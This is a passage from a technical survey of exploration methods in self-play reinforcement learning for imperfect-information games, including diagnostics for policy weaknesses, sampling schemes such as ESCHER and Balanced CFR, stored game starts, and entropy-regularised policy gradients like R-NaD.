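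Small differences also take many games to measure. Yu and colleagues played matches of 1,024 games, each scored plus or minus 1, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. Their method led its closest rival by 0.008 in Liar's Dice and 0.004 in Battleship, too little to distinguish from chance. Over a million hands, Fan and Farina's hold'em program beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 19 thousandths.

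Matches are still a useful second check. In experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Rudolph and colleagues, matches ranked the methods in much the same order as exploitability did. When the two rankings disagree, the designer should find out why before trusting either.

### Probing for the cause

These tests measure how weak a policy is. To fix the policy, the designer also needs to know where it is weak and how it became weak.

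**Visit counts.** A counter for each of the 27.3 million information states in abrupt Dark Hex takes about 110 megabytes. The designer should count each action separately, because a learner can face a bet thousands of times and almost never try calling it. It also helps to count how often each combination of hidden cards occurs at each information state, since the training program has access to those cards. In larger games, similar situations can share a counter, for instance those with the same betting so far.

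To find out which low visit counts matter, the designer can have the best response, or the trained exploiter, play against the frozen policy and compare how often each situation occurs in those games and in training. The first situations to examine are those that occur far more often against the exploiter than in training.

**Starting from a suspect position.** The designer sets up the position and trains a fresh exploiter from there. This removes the main reason exploiters miss weaknesses, which is that they have to find the position themselves. Each game should start just before the suspicious move, after an ordinary deal, so the exploiter can choose which hands to make the move with. Forcing the move with every hand lets bad hands drag down the average, which can hide a profitable attack. After training, the designer must multiply the result by how often an opponent could reach the position.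 The probe covers only positions the designer thinks to try.

**Exploitability with and without noise.** The designer measures exploitability in both the real game and the game the learner trained on, where every player, including the exploiter, moves at random with probability epsilon. For example, the Kuhn player 2 who relies on random moves for some of its bluffs is unexploitable in the noisy game but bluffs too rarely in the real one. If the gap between the two measurements shrinks when the designer retrains with a smaller epsilon, the opponents' noise is the likely cause.

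**Old checkpoints.** The designer can test for cycling by saving policies throughout training and playing a mixture of them, with one picked at random at the start of each game. If the learner is cycling, the mixture is much harder to exploit than a single checkpoint, for the same reason that averaging works in fictitious play. If all the checkpoints play alike, the mixture is no harder to exploit. In that case, the designer can look for information states where two actions have nearly equal values but the policy always picks the same one, which suggests that the policy can't mix between actions.

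The designer can repeat training with different random seeds to see how much the result depends on luck. In 3×3 Dark Hex, one population-based method that Rudolph and colleagues tested found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others, under the same settings.

A few runs can easily miss this kind of fault. If one run in five never reaches a decisive situation, there is about a one in three chance that five runs all reach it, and about a one in ten chance that ten runs do. A median score hides the unlucky runs, so it is better to report the worst run as well. Even if all the seeds agree, they may all have missed a situation that takes four or five deviations to reach.

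### Matching symptoms to causes

| Check | Never visited | Visited, but learned against distorted opponents | Visited, but the policy cycles or can't mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits at the weak spot | Few or none | Many | Many |
| Exploitability with training noise on | High | Low | High |
| Exploitability with noise off | High | Higher than with noise on | High |
| Mixture of old checkpoints | Still weak | Still weak | Much stronger if cycling, no better if stuck on one predictable policy |
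| Exploitability during training | Flat, with a sudden drop if a run finds the situation | Levels off, at a lower value when epsilon is smaller | Swings up and down if cycling, flat if stuck |
| Different seeds | Some runs may find the situation | Same bias in every run | Runs stop at different points in the cycle |
| Leduc poker score | Often good | Usually poor | Usually poor |

Two causes can occur together, since one player's missing visits also distort what the other learns.

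Cycling can also look like missing coverage. When an attacker drops a bluff that no longer works, the situation that bluff creates still has plenty of visits over the whole run, but most of them are old. The designer should also count visits in the most recent part of training, going back about as far as the replay memory does. If the total is high and the recent count is near zero, more exploration early in training won't help, because the learner has already found the situation and since stopped reaching it.

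## Directing exploration: sampling rules and starting positions

Raising epsilon is a wasteful way to reach a situation that training has missed, because it adds random moves everywhere else too. A designer can instead keep some randomness but direct it, either by changing the rule that picks moves during training or by starting some training games in the middle. Both methods produce games that the current policies would rarely play, so the learner has to correct for the difference.

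### Sampling one game at a time

Much of the research on sampling rules builds on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The regret of an action at an information state is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action there than by following its current policy. CFR multiplies this difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to that state. It leaves out the probability that the player's own moves lead there, so states the player currently avoids still count.

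The program adds up the regrets over many passes through the game and plays each action with a positive total in proportion to that total. If betting has a total regret of 3 and checking has 1, it bets 75% of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Exact CFR goes through the whole game on every pass, which is impossible in large games. Outcome sampling plays a single game instead and updates the regrets of one player. That player chooses action a with probability

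epsilon/|A| + (1 − epsilon) × π(a)

where π is its current policy. This is epsilon-greedy with a mixed policy in place of the greedy action. The opponent follows its own current policy without added noise, so random opponents don't distort the results. The players swap roles for the next game.

The updating player's random moves still need a correction. If the player makes a move in only 3% of games, the program divides the result by 0.03 so that the average over many games is correct. For a sequence of moves, it divides by the product of their probabilities. The deal and the opponent's moves need no correction, because they already occur as often as they should.

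Suppose a line of play always wins one chip, but the player's current policy never makes any of the moves in that line. Each decision has two actions, and epsilon is 0.06. The program's estimate for the line is the full weight in games that follow it and zero otherwise. The last two columns show the standard deviation of this estimate across games, in chips.

| Moves required | Chance per game | Weight | Variation, epsilon 0.06 | Variation, uniformly random play |
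|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 33 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.09% | 1,111 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.0027% | 37,037 | 192 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.000081% | 1,234,568 | 1,111 | 3.9 |

The program needs about 148,000 games to measure the value of the three-move line to within half a chip, and the line comes up in about four of them. With uniformly random play, it needs 28 games. A neural network has even more trouble than a table, because it has to fit values that are almost always zero and occasionally 37,037.

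The problem can be hard to see in small games. El Jaafari (2025), in *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, tracked a related weight in Kuhn and Leduc poker, and its maximum never rose above about 3. This weight compares the probability of a whole game under the current policy with its probability under the sampling rule, so it stays small when the two are similar. The best Kuhn run used no uniform mixing and reached an exploitability of 0.063, compared with 0.172 when every component was switched on. Kuhn hands have at most three moves, so this result is weak evidence about longer games.

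### DREAM and its learned baseline

Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), in *DREAM*, combined outcome sampling with neural networks and attacked the variance with a baseline. The baseline is a second network that predicts the value of each action. It receives both players' information, which is available during training. If the player takes action a, which it had probability p of sampling, the program estimates the action's value as

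baseline + (observed result − baseline) / p

For the actions the player didn't take, the estimate is the baseline. Suppose an action is worth 2 chips and the player samples it 3% of the time. Without a baseline, the estimate is 67 in the games where the player takes the action and zero in the rest. With a baseline of 1.8, it is 8.5 in those games and 1.8 in the rest. Both average 2, but the second varies far less because only the difference between the action's value and the baseline is divided by 0.03. A better baseline makes that difference smaller.

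Among methods that don't need a perfect simulator of the game, DREAM was the strongest of its time in Leduc poker and a simplified Texas hold'em. It performed poorly without its baseline.

Two sources of variance remain. The baseline covers the players' moves but not the deal, so a lucky card can still produce a large difference, which the program then divides by a small probability. DREAM also weights each stored example by one over the probability of the updating player's earlier moves, to make up for how rarely that player reaches some information states. An information state that the player reaches through two moves of 3% probability each gets a weight of 1,111, however good the baseline is.

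### ESCHER's fixed sampling policy

*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removes both weights. To avoid weighting the rest of the game, it estimates regret from a value network that receives the full true position, instead of from the final result. An action's estimated regret is the network's value for that action minus its value for following the current policy. This gives an estimate for every legal action at each information state the game passes through.

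To avoid importance weighting the moves that lead to an information state, the updating player chooses its moves from a policy that stays fixed throughout training. The opponent still follows its current policy. On average, the recorded regret is then the true regret multiplied by w, the probability that the fixed policy's own moves lead to that information state. Multiplying by w doesn't change the player's policy, because that policy depends only on the ratios between regrets. If w is 0.01, regrets of 3 for betting and 1 for the other action become 0.03 and 0.01, and the player still bets 75% of the time.

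The argument depends on the sampling policy staying fixed. If that policy reached an information state in 10% of games early in training and 1% later, the early regrets would count ten times as much as the later ones, and the totals would favor replies to outdated opponents.

McAleer and colleagues found that the variance of ESCHER's regret estimates was orders of magnitude lower than DREAM's. ESCHER also beat DREAM and neural fictitious self-play in phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, and the gap grew with the size of the game. In dark chess, where players can't see all of their opponent's pieces, it won more than 90% of its games against them. Removing either change made the variance worse. (In the later comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, tuned policy-gradient methods matched or beat CFR-based methods such as this one.)

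ESCHER's fixed policy picks uniformly among the legal actions, so it needs many samples in long games. If the updating player makes ten decisions with three actions each, it follows any particular sequence of its own moves, including the one it would actually choose, once in 59,049 games on average. An epsilon-greedy player with epsilon at 0.06 follows its greedy sequence in 66% of games. If one of the three actions is a fold, a uniform player gets through ten decisions without folding in only 1.7% of hands.

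The theory has the same weakness, because the bound that McAleer and colleagues proved on the player's regret is inversely proportional to the smallest w anywhere in the game. They name finding better fixed policies as an open problem. The value network may be another weak point. As published, it trains on games that the current policies play, so it has to generalize to estimate the values of moves those policies never make.

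### Balanced exploration

Uniform play does worst when most of the game tree's information states lie behind a few moves. In *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023) choose each action with probability proportional to the number of information states beneath it.

Suppose a player faces up to ten decisions in a row, and at each it can either go quiet or press on. Going quiet leads to a single information state at the final decision, a different one for each of the ten points where the player can do so. Pressing on all ten times leads to one of 1,000 others, depending on the cards and the opponent's moves, so the final decision has 1,010 information states in total.

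At the first decision, going quiet can lead to only one of these and pressing on can lead to 1,009, so the balanced policy presses on with probability 1,009/1,010. At the second decision the probability is 1,008/1,009, and so on down to 1,000/1,001. The product of these probabilities is 1,000/1,010. If the cards and the opponent lead to the thousand states equally often, the two rules compare as follows.

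| | Uniform | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Games that reach the thousand states | 0.1% | 99% |
| Games per visit to any one of them | 1,024,000 | 1,010 |
| Games in which the player goes quiet at once | 50% | 0.1% |
| Visits to each of the thousand in 10 million games | 10 | 9,900 |

The balanced policy still produces large weights, because each quiet line comes up once in 1,010 games and gets a weight of 1,010. But that weight applies to ten quiet states, compared with a thousand under uniform play, where the weight is 1,024.

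Each depth of the game has its own balanced policy. Before depth five, the policy for that depth chooses each action in proportion to the number of depth-five information states beneath it, and at depth five it chooses at random. With only the policy for the last decision, a player would learn little about early decisions such as whether to fold. A fold ends the hand and has no information states beneath it, so that policy would never fold.

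Bai and colleagues used these policies in two algorithms for two-player zero-sum games. One of them, Balanced CFR, plays one game per depth in each round. The updating player follows that depth's balanced policy up to the decision in question and its own current policy afterward, and the program divides by the balanced policy's probabilities. Write X and Y for the two players' numbers of information states, A and B for their numbers of actions, and gap for the distance from equilibrium the designer will accept. The number of games needed is at most proportional to

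(X × A + Y × B) / gap²

apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the length of the game. Bai and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than this in general, again leaving those factors aside. The best earlier result had X² and Y² in place of X and Y. In Leduc poker, each player has 468 information states and 1,092 pairs of information state and action. For a gap of 0.1, the new formula gives about 220,000 games and the old one about 100 million. Both figures leave out constants and the length factor, so only their ratio means much.

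The designer has to know the tree's structure in advance to count what lies beneath each action. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because one pass through the tree is enough. No program could make that pass in no-limit hold'em, though a designer might be able to estimate the counts from the rules. Counting this way also gives every information state equal weight, so a large branch gets many visits even if it is full of absurd positions.

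### Exploring without random moves

In 2021, Kozuno, Ménard and colleagues, in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games...*, showed that a learner can do without a separate sampling rule. Both players follow their current policies. After each game, the program estimates the loss for each move made, dividing by the probability of the player's own moves up to and including that one, plus a small constant γ:

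estimated loss = observed loss / (probability of the player's moves + γ)

The constant γ caps the weight. Suppose the player's moves lead to some action once in a thousand games and the true loss there is 1. With γ at 0.01, the estimate in those games is 91 instead of 1,000, and its average over all games falls from 1 to 0.09. If the player reached the action in half of all games, the average would be 0.98, close to the true loss.

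The learner therefore underestimates the losses from rarely tried actions and keeps trying them, which is why the technique is called implicit exploration. It introduces a known bias to limit the variance, and γ shrinks as the number of games grows. The program needs to know only the legal actions at the information states it encounters and rough limits on the size of the game. Kozuno and colleagues also warn that uniform choice is not necessarily a good exploration rule when the tree is unbalanced.

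The drawback is the older bound, with X² and Y². Bai and colleagues' other algorithm, Balanced Online Mirror Descent, improves on this bound by replacing the constant γ with γ times the balanced policy's probability of the same moves. It also adjusts how much the policy can change at each information state.

*Local and Adaptive Mirror Descents in Extensive-Form Games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2024) returns to a fixed sampling policy like ESCHER's. To estimate losses, its method, LocalOMD, divides only by the probability of sampling the current action. With three actions and uniform sampling, this gives a weight of 3 at any depth. In the methods it replaces, the estimated loss can grow exponentially with depth.

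LocalOMD uses online mirror descent, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that falls as the action's estimated loss rises. Unlike in regret matching, its policy doesn't depend on ratios alone, so the multiplier w would change the size of each step. Fiegel and colleagues therefore build w into the learning rate of each information state. Any sampling policy that gives every action some probability then leads to an equilibrium. A balanced policy, which counts all the actions beneath each choice, gives a bound of the same order as Bai and colleagues'.

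| Method | How the updating player moves in training | What the program divides by | Games needed, up to smaller factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit exploration | Current policy | Probability of all its moves, plus γ | (X²A + Y²B) / gap² |
| Balanced CFR | Balanced policy, then current policy | Balanced policy's probability of its moves | (XA + YB) / gap² |
| LocalOMD with balanced sampling | Balanced policy throughout | Probability of the current action | (XA + YB) / gap² |

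Fiegel and colleagues compared LocalOMD with Balanced CFR and with BalancedFTRL, an earlier method that samples from the current policy. They ran each five times on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. LocalOMD beat Balanced CFR throughout, mainly because Balanced CFR needs separate games for each depth. BalancedFTRL did better than LocalOMD in Liar's Dice and worse in Leduc poker. The fixed-sampling methods had less variable loss estimates, as intended.

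All these guarantees apply to programs that store a separate entry for each information state. They don't cover neural networks, which Bai and colleagues left to future work. The theorem behind ESCHER also assumes a table, along with a perfect value function. In a game with more information states than a program could ever visit, a bound proportional to their number gives no useful guarantee, and the results in large games depend on how well the networks generalize.

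It's also unclear whether balanced sampling is the best choice in an ordinary game, since its advantage is in the worst case. Fiegel and colleagues suggest sampling from the learner's average policy instead and restarting occasionally with an updated average. This would direct practice toward positions that good players reach.

### Starting games in the middle

A program that can set up any position doesn't need to find it by exploring. Salimans and Chen's cliff walk showed how much this helps a single learner. In May 2026, Lanier and colleagues extended the idea to two-player games with hidden information in a method called Data-Augmented Game Starts.

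Each training game begins from a stored position with probability β, and from the ordinary start otherwise. The program picks uniformly among stored positions, which come from recorded games. Each one includes the full state of the game, such as both players' cards, but the program shows each player only what that player would know. The recorded players have to be competent at the mechanics of the game, such as moving and aiming in a shooter, but their strategy can be poor.

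To test the method, Lanier and colleagues made Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel much harder to explore. Before each move, the player must walk across an empty grid to the square that stands for that move. It can step in four directions or stay put, and it gets exactly as many steps as the shortest path requires. If it isn't on one of the move squares when its steps run out, it forfeits the game for a payoff one point worse than the worst ordinary result. Neither player sees the other walking, so the program can convert any policy into an ordinary Kuhn or Goofspiel policy and compute its exploitability exactly.

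In the easier version, the squares are 10 steps away. A player that moves at random follows any given path once in 9.8 million tries. At most 252 shortest paths lead to a square at that distance, so the player arrives on time at best once in about 39,000 tries. In the harder version, the distance is 20 steps and the chance is at best one in 500 million.

The learners trained for 16 million steps, enough for at most 800,000 walks of 20 steps per player. The stored positions came from 1,000 games by a scripted player that always walked correctly but chose its moves in the card game at random. Lanier and colleagues used two policy-gradient learners, one with an entropy bonus and the other with a penalty for straying from a moving average of its own past versions. They tuned the settings separately for every combination of learner, game and β, and kept the best.

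| Version | Ordinary starts only | With stored positions |
|---|---|---|
| No walking | Low exploitability in both games | About the same |
| Goofspiel, 10 steps | Stalls at about 4 to 6 | Much lower |
| Goofspiel, 20 steps | Stalls at about 6.0, no real learning | Keeps improving |

Kuhn poker showed the same pattern, though less strongly. In Goofspiel, starting every game from a stored position worked better than starting half of them that way, probably because the learner got little from ordinary games, most of which ended in a forfeit.

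None of these learners used epsilon-greedy. The stalled baseline explored by sampling from its own policy, usually with an entropy bonus. An epsilon-greedy learner would probably stall too, because it would need just as many exact steps in a row.

The recordings were also unusually complete. Kuhn poker has six deals and five betting sequences, so 1,000 games with random choices almost certainly include every possible hand many times. Recordings of people playing a large game would have gaps, most likely around moves that few people make. Lanier and colleagues assume that skilled players' games cover the important situations, but haven't yet tested this on human data. They also mention Go-Explore, a method for single-player games that needs no recordings because it restarts from states the learner has already discovered.

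### When stored positions give the wrong beliefs

A stored position also contains hidden facts, so when training starts from stored positions, those facts occur as often as they did in the recordings. Lanier and colleagues built a small game in which this misleads the learner. Player 1 chooses action 1 or action 2, then player 2 chooses between the same actions without seeing player 1's choice. The table shows player 1's winnings.

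| | Player 2 takes action 1 | Player 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes action 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1 takes action 2 | 1 | −10 |

At equilibrium, both players take action 1 with probability 11/13, or about 85%, and player 1 loses 9/13 of a point on average. Suppose instead that the recorded players chose at random. Half of the stored positions are the start of the game. In the other half, player 1 has already made its hidden choice, which is action 2 half the time, so player 2 averages zero with action 1 and 4.5 points with action 2.

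If every training game starts from a stored position, action 2 is always better for player 2, whatever player 1 does in the games it starts. Player 1's best reply is then always to take action 1. In the real game, this pair of policies has an exploitability of 1, because player 2 could switch to action 1 and gain two points. The trained learners' exploitability settled above 0.7, even in the version without walking.

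Mixing in ordinary starts reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With β at 0.5, player 2 is indifferent between its actions only if player 1 takes action 1 about 96% of the time in the games that start normally. This makes player 1 too predictable, and the pair's exploitability is about 0.12. Lanier and colleagues proved that the equilibrium of this game shifts for any β above zero.

Their remedy adds a one-bit flag to every player's input, showing whether the game began from the ordinary start or a stored position. The policy can then differ between the two kinds of game, so the skewed beliefs in one don't affect the other. Lanier and colleagues proved that any equilibrium of the flagged game, restricted to ordinary starts, is an equilibrium of the original. The network uses the same parameters for both kinds of game, so walking skills learned from stored positions carry over to ordinary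 games. After training, the designer sets the flag to "ordinary start".

With the flag and β at 0.5, the learners reached low exploitability in the small game and also learned to walk 20 steps. The flag can't help when β is 1, because the network never trains on ordinary starts.

Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed little sign of bias even without ordinary starts. A designer can't count on that in a new game, and the flag adds almost no overhead.

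### A curriculum of distances in Generals.io

Another way to make a distant goal reachable is to move it closer at first. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) does this in an online strategy game. Two players expand their territory across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and the first to capture the other's base wins. Each player sees only its own cells and their neighbors, plus a scoreboard with both players' total land and army. The learner gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the game ends.

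The bases in a real game are at least 17 steps apart. To win, a player has to build an army, find the hidden base and arrive with more units than the defender has. The army shrinks on the way, because each move leaves at least one unit behind. A randomly initialized policy rarely does all this by chance, so almost no games produce a win or loss to learn from.

Straka and colleagues therefore increase the distance between the bases over five stages: 2 to 6 steps, 4 to 8, 6 to 13, 11 to 17, and 17 to 28. Training moves to the next stage when the learner's greedy policy wins at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moves at random. This threshold is low, but meeting it shows that the learner can find and capture a base at that distance.

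This curriculum also distorts beliefs, since a learner in the first stage should expect the enemy base to be close to its own. It needs no flag because the last stage, where the learner spends the rest of its training, uses distances like those of the real game. One of the trained network's 56 attention heads, which set how much weight each area of the board gets, seems to reflect the correct belief. At the start of a game, this head spreads its attention over a broad band around the player's own base, consistent with the 17-step minimum. Once the players have met but before the enemy base is visible, its attention peaks on the correct 3-by-3 block of cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues did not test whether the network's moves depend on this head.

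Within each stage, the learner explores through an entropy bonus and always plays against the current version of itself. After seven days of training on four graphics cards, it played on the public ranking ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two top-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the previous best learned program, which had started from imitation of expert games.

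Straka and colleagues also tested several of their design choices, measuring strength in Elo points (a 150-point lead means winning about 70% of games).

- **Averaged parameters.** Instead of the final network, they deployed a moving average of its parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. The average was ahead by 65 points on average from the 4,000th update on, and by 32 at the end. They suggest that it retains replies to opponents the current network no longer meets.
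- **Filtering the data.** They trained only on the moves whose results differed most from expectation. After 24 hours, runs that kept 25%, 50% or 75% of the moves were 150 to 250 points ahead of runs that kept everything. The gain came from cheaper updates, since learning per game turn was about equally fast. Keeping 25% was also the least reliable setting, and one of its five runs finished below every unfiltered run.
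- **Extra rewards.** Adding rewards for gaining land and army put the learner 150 points ahead after 24 hours and 90 ahead after 48. The final program used only wins and losses.
- **Schedules.** Three ways of shrinking the learning rate and the entropy bonus gave similar strength, with one run each.

They did not ablate the curriculum. They report that training at full distance from the start was not effective but give no figures, so how much the curriculum contributed is unknown.

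## Entropy bonuses and regularised policy gradients

The Generals.io program explored with an entropy bonus instead of epsilon-greedy, as do many other programs that learn by policy gradients. In self-play, the bonus keeps the learner trying different moves and can also stop two learners from cycling through counters to each other's strategies. However, it leaves the trained policy slightly too random, and several recent methods try to remove the excess randomness.

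### How the bonus spreads probability

The entropy of a policy at an information state measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the legal actions:

H(π) = − sum over a of π(a) × log π(a)

The learner maximises its expected payoff plus α × H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy and α is the entropy coefficient, also called the temperature. With two actions, the entropy is 0 if the policy always picks the same one, 0.20 for a 95–5 split and 0.69 for an even split, which is the maximum. At a single decision where action a is worth q(a), the best policy under this objective plays each action with probability proportional to exp(q(a)/α). This is the Boltzmann exploration formula, so how often the learner plays a worse action depends on how much worse it seems.

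The table shows how often a learner with two actions plays the one it rates lower.

| Gap between the ratings | Temperature 0.05 | Temperature 0.2 | Epsilon-greedy, epsilon 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 38% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 8% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 2 in a billion | 0.7% | 3% |

At a temperature of 0.05, the entropy bonus gives the worse of two actions more trials than epsilon-greedy does as long as the gap between their estimated values is below about 0.17. That suits games with hidden information, where near-ties are common. But a learner with the entropy bonus almost stops trying an action that it wrongly rates as terrible. Over 10 million visits to a decision where one action is rated a full point worse, the epsilon-greedy learner tries that action 300,000 times, while the learner with the entropy bonus probably never tries it.

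In the two-move bluff, the learner rated the second bet at −2 chips when it was really worth 2, yet epsilon-greedy play still made both bets about 9,000 times in 10 million games. A policy at a temperature of 0.2 would make both about 500 times, and at 0.05 almost never. A policy-gradient learner starts with nearly equal probabilities, so it tries everything early on, but a few bad early results can still make it neglect a good move in this way.

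A designer can set epsilon to zero after training, but the randomness from an entropy bonus remains because it is part of the network's output. Each learner therefore trains against opponents who play as they will after training, which avoids the mismatch that made player 1 call too often with a queen in Kuhn poker. But the trained policy keeps making mistakes that lose little. Suppose player 1 always checks and otherwise plays its equilibrium policy. Betting a king is then worth 1/6 of a chip more to player 2 than checking it. Player 2 would check the king 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and 30% of the time at 0.2.

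The temperature is in the same units as the payoffs, so a temperature of 0.05 has a different effect in a game played for one point than in one played for 200 chips. PPO, the most common policy-gradient method, usually rescales its advantage estimates in each batch so that their standard deviation is 1. The effective temperature is then the entropy coefficient times the original standard deviation, so the table is only a rough guide to what a given coefficient does.

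Without an entropy bonus, policies tend to become less random during training. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) tracked this in a card game in which players race to empty their hands. PPO's policy became increasingly deterministic without the bonus, and larger bonus coefficients kept it more random.

### Why the bonus stops the cycling

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learning rule called magnetic mirror descent (MMD). At each information state, it replaces the current policy π_t with the policy π that maximises

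(average of q_t(a) when a is drawn from π) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are the same.

- The first term is the expected payoff, using the current estimates q_t.
- The second penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, called the magnet. If the magnet is uniform, this penalty equals a constant minus α times the entropy, so it works exactly like an entropy bonus.
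- The third penalises distance from the current policy, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The step size is η.

The maximisation has an exact solution:

π_{t+1}(a) is proportional to [ π_t(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × exp(η q_t(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη))

Suppose a policy bets 10% of the time, betting is worth 0.4 more than checking, the magnet policy is uniform, α is 0.2 and η is 0.5. The payoff term alone would raise the betting rate to 12%, and the pull towards the magnet alone would also raise it to 12%. Together they raise it to 14%. If the action values stayed the same, repeated updates would settle at 88%, which is the Boltzmann probability for a gap of 0.4 at this α.

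In self-play, an action's value changes as the opponent's policy changes. In matching pennies, each player's best side depends on which side the other currently favors, and ordinary updates make the two policies circle the 50–50 equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1 and no magnet, each update moves a pair of policies near the equilibrium about 0.5% farther from it, so the distance grows by about 64% in 100 updates. With a uniform magnet and α at 0.2, the pull toward the magnet is stronger than this outward drift, and the policies spiral inward. The distance shrinks by about 1.5% per update, and less than a quarter of it is left after 100.

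Sokota and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games where each player moves once, MMD converges exponentially fast to a fixed point if α is above zero and the step size is small enough. The largest step size their proof allows is α divided by the square of the largest payoff, so a weaker bonus requires smaller steps. If the largest payoff is 1, the limit is 0.2 when α is 0.2 and 0.05 when α is 0.05.

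For games with several moves, their proof applies to a version that works with probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Deep learning uses a simpler version that updates each information state separately. They observed in experiments that this version also converges, but did not prove it. In small games such as Kuhn and Leduc poker, it was competitive with counterfactual regret minimization, and they describe it as the first standard reinforcement learning algorithm to do so.

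### The quantal response equilibrium

The fixed point differs from the Nash equilibria of the original game. With a uniform magnet it is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player plays every action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's expected payoff against the other player's strategy. Players in this equilibrium make mistakes, but the more payoff a mistake loses, the less often they make it. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995.

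The size of the bias depends on α. The double-scissors version of rock-paper-scissors is small enough to solve directly, and its best mix is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors.

| Temperature α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability (points per game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40.7% | 39.3% | 20.0% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 42.4% | 37.1% | 20.5% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 30.6% | 26.7% | 0.23 |

No epsilon-greedy player can get below 0.2 in this game. A moderate entropy bonus does much better because it makes the player's randomness depend on what the actions are worth.

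The bias is worse when a game offers many bad moves. Suppose a decision has two good moves and 98 others that are each one point worse. At a temperature of 0.2, the policy plays a bad move a quarter of the time, although it plays each one only about once in 400 times. At 0.05, it practically never plays them.

The standard remedy is annealing: shrinking the entropy coefficient during training so that the fixed point moves toward a Nash equilibrium. The learner follows the fixed point if the coefficient doesn't shrink too fast. Some designers lower the coefficient linearly to zero. Others use a power law, which drops quickly at first, then levels off and never reaches zero, as in the program Ataraxos.

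In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma with annealing the entropy bonus. They added the walking task from Lanier and colleagues to rock-paper-scissors, so a player who doesn't reach a square in time forfeits. While the bonus is strong, it pushes the policy toward every step equally, including steps that lead to a forfeit. By the time the bonus is weak enough for the policy to walk reliably, it is too weak to make the policy mix its throws, so the policy settles close to a single throw.

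### Moving the reference policy

Instead of weakening the pull, a designer can move the magnet. If the magnet is close to an equilibrium, the pull toward it does little harm, even when it is strong. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) puts a bound on the harm. If the magnet's exploitability is e, the largest payoff is R and the regularisation weight is η, the regularised equilibrium has an exploitability of at most

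e + R × √(4e/η)

Exploitability here is the sum of both players' possible gains, rather than half that sum. With R at 1 and η at 0.2, a magnet with an exploitability of 0.0001 gives a result of at most 0.045. The bound is loose, but it falls to zero as the magnet approaches an equilibrium.

**Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD)** is the algorithm behind DeepNash, the Stratego program described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022). It repeats three steps.

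1. Change the rewards. Whenever a player takes action a, it pays its opponent η × log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), where π_ref is the reference policy. Taking an action more often than the reference does therefore costs something, and taking it less often earns something. The game stays zero-sum.
2. Train on the changed game until the policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference, and start again.

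Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, starting from a very poor reference in which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time. The first row after the start is their result, and the next two rows are calculated from the same equations.

| Round | Player 1 chooses heads | Player 2 chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
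| 3 | 48% | 50% |

Within each round, the policies can't cycle because their distance from that round's settling point, measured by a suitable formula, can only fall. Over successive rounds, the settling points converge to a Nash equilibrium. Putting the penalty into the rewards also makes the learner account for penalties on its later moves, whereas PPO's ordinary entropy bonus counts only the randomness of the current move.

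In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a game often lasts hundreds of moves. DeepNash learned Stratego without search or data from human games. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong players on the Gravon platform and ranked third on the site. It also won more than 97% of its games against eight existing programs.

The network gave every legal action some probability, so the trained policy still occasionally blundered. Perolat and colleagues reduced these blunders by setting very small probabilities to zero and rounding the rest, first during the last phase of training and then with further filters during real games. A designer who trains with an entropy bonus can use the same clean-up, as long as the threshold is lower than any probability the player needs for bluffing.

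**NashPG.** Yu and colleagues also reset the reference policy, but they put the penalty directly into the policy's training objective, so the rest of the algorithm can be ordinary PPO. Their version differs from plain self-play PPO by about 20 lines of code. In most of their experiments, they replaced the reference policy with a copy of the current policy every 10,000 updates, 25 times in total.

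An idealised version of the algorithm, which solves each regularised game exactly, provably gets strictly closer to an equilibrium in every round. The practical algorithm has no such guarantee. It stops each round after a fixed number of updates, and it averages the penalty over the information states the current players reach, so each state's weight depends on how both of them play.

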